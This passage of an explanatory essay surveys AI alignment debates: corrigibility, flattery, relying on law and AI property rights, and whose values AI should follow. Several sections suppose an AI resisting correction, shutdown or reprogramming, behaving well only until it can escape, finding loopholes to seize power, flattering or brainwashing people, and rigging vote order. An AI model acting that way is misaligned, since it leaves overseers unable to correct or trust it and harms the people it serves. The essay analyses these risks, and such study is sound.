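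### Does corrigibility need human-like motives?

Yudkowsky and Soares also think corrigible AI is a better near-term goal than sovereign AI, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. They argue that present methods give a machine a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. At least one of those drives is likely to be open-ended, so the machine could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. A superintelligence would also constantly meet situations unlike anything in its training, where the same drives could make it behave very differently.

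Carlsmith replies that a single open-ended want would lead an AI to seize power only if it outweighed all the AI's reasons not to. He adds that an AI's motives can be strange in general without failing in the cases that matter, just as image classifiers correctly identify most new pictures of cats even though they can misclassify doctored ones.

Carlsmith imagines one machine that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second machine would still be safe if the two concepts agreed in the situations it actually faced. Any two people probably disagree about whether certain bizarre statements would count as lies, but that alone is no reason to trust one less than the other in an ordinary emergency. Carlsmith suspects that small errors in a concept matter less when a machine uses it to rule actions out than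 when it tries to produce as much of something as possible. A machine with a slightly odd idea of cats can still recognise one, but it might go badly wrong if it tried to create the most cat-like thing possible.

One difficulty is that machines can look for loopholes. A machine averse to lying might find a way to take over without lying. In the formula, *I* would have to be high for every route to power, including routes nobody had thought of. Engineers can't solve this by making each rule absolute, because a machine with an absolute rule against lying might care only about reducing the chance that something it said would count as a lie.

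Carlsmith accepts that these difficulties are serious and calls reliance on powerful machines with alien motives extremely dangerous. He places his hope in machines of intermediate ability. Engineers could increase a machine's ability only while it had no chance of seizing power, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. Machines that followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 could then help with research on making their successors safe. One commenter objected that a machine that cared only about reward would behave well while under control but might stop once it was clever enough to escape.

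A functionally human machine would have a human concept of honesty, so people could more easily predict how it would apply that concept in new situations. But, like most people, it would resist correction. Carlsmith points out that people can be fairly safe without being corrigible, because few of them want to kill everyone else. To make such a machine corrigible, engineers would have to remove or overpower its wish to live and to keep its own values, and it would then no longer be functionally human. Carlsmith acknowledges that the result would resemble a servant kept obedient by its own motives, which raises ethical questions even if it is safe.

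Byrnes instead objects that a machine will flatter people if it wants their immediate approval, and may brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval. One that wants to be helpful in the ordinary sense may still flatter them, since most people don't think it helpful to keep pressing an unwelcome point. He considers the reply that a flattering machine could still be useful on tasks whose results people can check, but doubts that any such task would do enough to protect the world from a dangerous AI.

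Engineers would have to define brainwashing to rule it out. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers a rule that the machine must leave people wanting what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information changes what people want too. A patient who learns that a lump is cancerous may change her plans for the year, so a machine under this rule couldn't tell her. A better test might be whether the machine moves people towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to think. Byrnes doesn't know how to train a machine to aim at anything so abstract.

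Corrigibility also protects the people who give an AI its instructions better than it protects anyone else. A cooperative robot that serves its owner's wishes without adopting them as its own is safe for its owner, but her neighbours may have reason to fear it if she wants their land. People have long used law to protect themselves from neighbours who want their land.

### Relying on law

Hanson suggests that people should care more about whether future machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. The inhabitants don't need to share their taste in music. He expects that people could live comfortably on their savings, even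 in a very strange world, if the same laws that protected humans also kept the peace among the robots.

The argument depends on the robots having a reason to keep those laws for humans too. If robots could take a human's house whenever they liked, other robots might worry that their own property would be next. But they might learn to distinguish taking from humans from taking from robots. Most young people expect to grow old, which gives them a selfish reason to protect the old, whereas robots wouldn't expect to become human.

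In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would push humans and advanced AI systems towards conflict. Under that law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI will want to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its current goals.

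Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. In the invented payoffs below, the first number in each pair is the humans' and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

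If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Threatening the AI with punishment would do little good, because it already expects its owners to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would help. Such a right would benefit the AI only at humans' expense, and the AI would have no reason to believe that humans would keep respecting it.

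One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victims of a breach would not be around to sue. But the two sides could make many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both better off, and because a war would end them all, both sides would have a reason to avoid one.

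Suppose that future trade is worth *T* to each side, and that both get it only if both keep the peace. Peace then pays each side 3 + *T*, which is better than attacking a peaceful partner if *T* is above 1. In this simplified version, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so trade doesn't guarantee peace. If *q* is the chance that the other side will keep the peace, then keeping the peace is better when

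*q*(3 + *T*) > 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/*T*

If trade is worth 10, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to do so. If trade is worth 2, the chance has to be above 50%.

Property would also give an AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that similar incentives may explain why countries that trade heavily with each other go to war less often.

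### Do such bargains need equals?

Much then depends on whether humans would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that the weaker party in a trade can still be useful. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays Betty, an accountant, $300 to do it, even though Betty takes twice as long. An AI that was better than people at everything might similarly hire them so that it could use its own resources for something more valuable.

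This works only if people don't use up the resource that the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people generously to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so if the AI is short of energy, it will prefer to maintain the servers itself, and it will have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

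Even when trade benefits both sides, one side may gain more by robbing the other. Comparative advantage explains why Alice hires Betty, but not why Alice doesn't also take Betty's house. Part of the reason is that the police would stop her. If an AI could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, it might gain more by taking everything humans own than by trading for their labour. The bargain is therefore most secure while neither side can easily win a war, as was the case with the actress and her copy.

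Salib and Goldstein reply that weaker groups often keep their property. Non-citizens usually can't vote, and foreign companies have no political rights, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their contracts become worthless, because that would end a profitable relationship. But governments also face courts, voters and other governments, and an AI that had defeated everyone would not. To preserve a balance, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their affairs private.

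They think this might not wrong an AI that places no value on things like privacy. A functionally human AI would value such things about as much as we do. It would be a good candidate for rights to trade and own property, since it would want many of the things that contracts provide and would understand promises as people do. But it would also have the strongest case against the restrictions meant to keep the arrangement safe, and it might well resent them, as people resent being denied privacy or children.

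### Who decides when people disagree?

People would also have to settle many questions before they could build any of these machines. A vegetarian may object to a machine that has sympathy only for people. Supporters and opponents of an alcohol ban would choose different donors to copy. If two people give a corrigible machine contradictory instructions, someone must decide which it follows. Someone must also decide which laws a legal system contains.

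The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) is a standard discussion of this problem. As Bashir summarises it, Gabriel separates the technical question of how to align AI with human values from the question of which or whose values AI should have. He considers six things an AI could follow. Suppose a man with heart disease asks his AI assistant to order a bacon sandwich.

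| What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| His instructions | Order exactly what he said, even if the nearest bacon sandwich on sale is in another city |
| His intentions | Order from a café nearby, as he obviously meant |
| The preferences his behaviour reveals | Add the cake he always buys, although he says he shouldn't |
| The preferences he would have if informed | Order what he would choose after reading his latest test results |
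| His interests | Order something good for his heart, whatever he would choose |
| Moral values | Consider the pig as well |

These differ even when only one person is involved. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes AI for "human flourishing", which is closest to serving people's interests. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper. But a monk and a stockbroker have different ideas of flourishing. A pluralist could let each define it for himself and give each an assistant that helped him live that way. This would work well for prayer and investment, but much less well for decisions that bind both of them, such as which side of a river gets the higher embankment.

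Gabriel looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, and discusses three ways to find them. He doesn't think people have to discover the true morality before they can align AI.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as basic human rights. People almost everywhere approve of helping family and returning favours, which suggests that such principles exist. But shared rules often give no answer when they conflict, and disputes about AI will often be about such conflicts.

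Another method is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. The actress was in that position the night before she was copied, and she would have chosen to divide the food equally. The method deals well with selfishness, because nobody knows which self to favour, but it does less to resolve moral disagreement. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian would still want different futures even if neither knew their place in them.

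People could also vote, or combine their preferences in some other way. Suppose a town asks its AI to spend a windfall on a clinic, a temple or a park, and three equal groups of residents rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Clinic | Temple | Park |
| **Group 2** | Temple | Park | Clinic |
| **Group 3** | Park | Clinic | Temple |

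Two-thirds of the town prefer the clinic to the temple, two-thirds prefer the temple to the park, and two-thirds prefer the park to the clinic. Whichever project the AI chooses, a majority would have preferred one particular alternative. If the town votes on two projects at a time, the order of the votes determines which project wins. An AI that set the order could therefore get the project it preferred while faithfully carrying out every vote.

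Voting also requires a decision about who can vote. If functionally human machines could vote and copy themselves, one machine and its copies could outvote everyone else within a day. If they couldn't vote, minds that work just as ours do would live under rules made entirely by others. The veil of ignorance raises the same difficulty, because people behind it would have to know whether they might turn out to be one of the machines.
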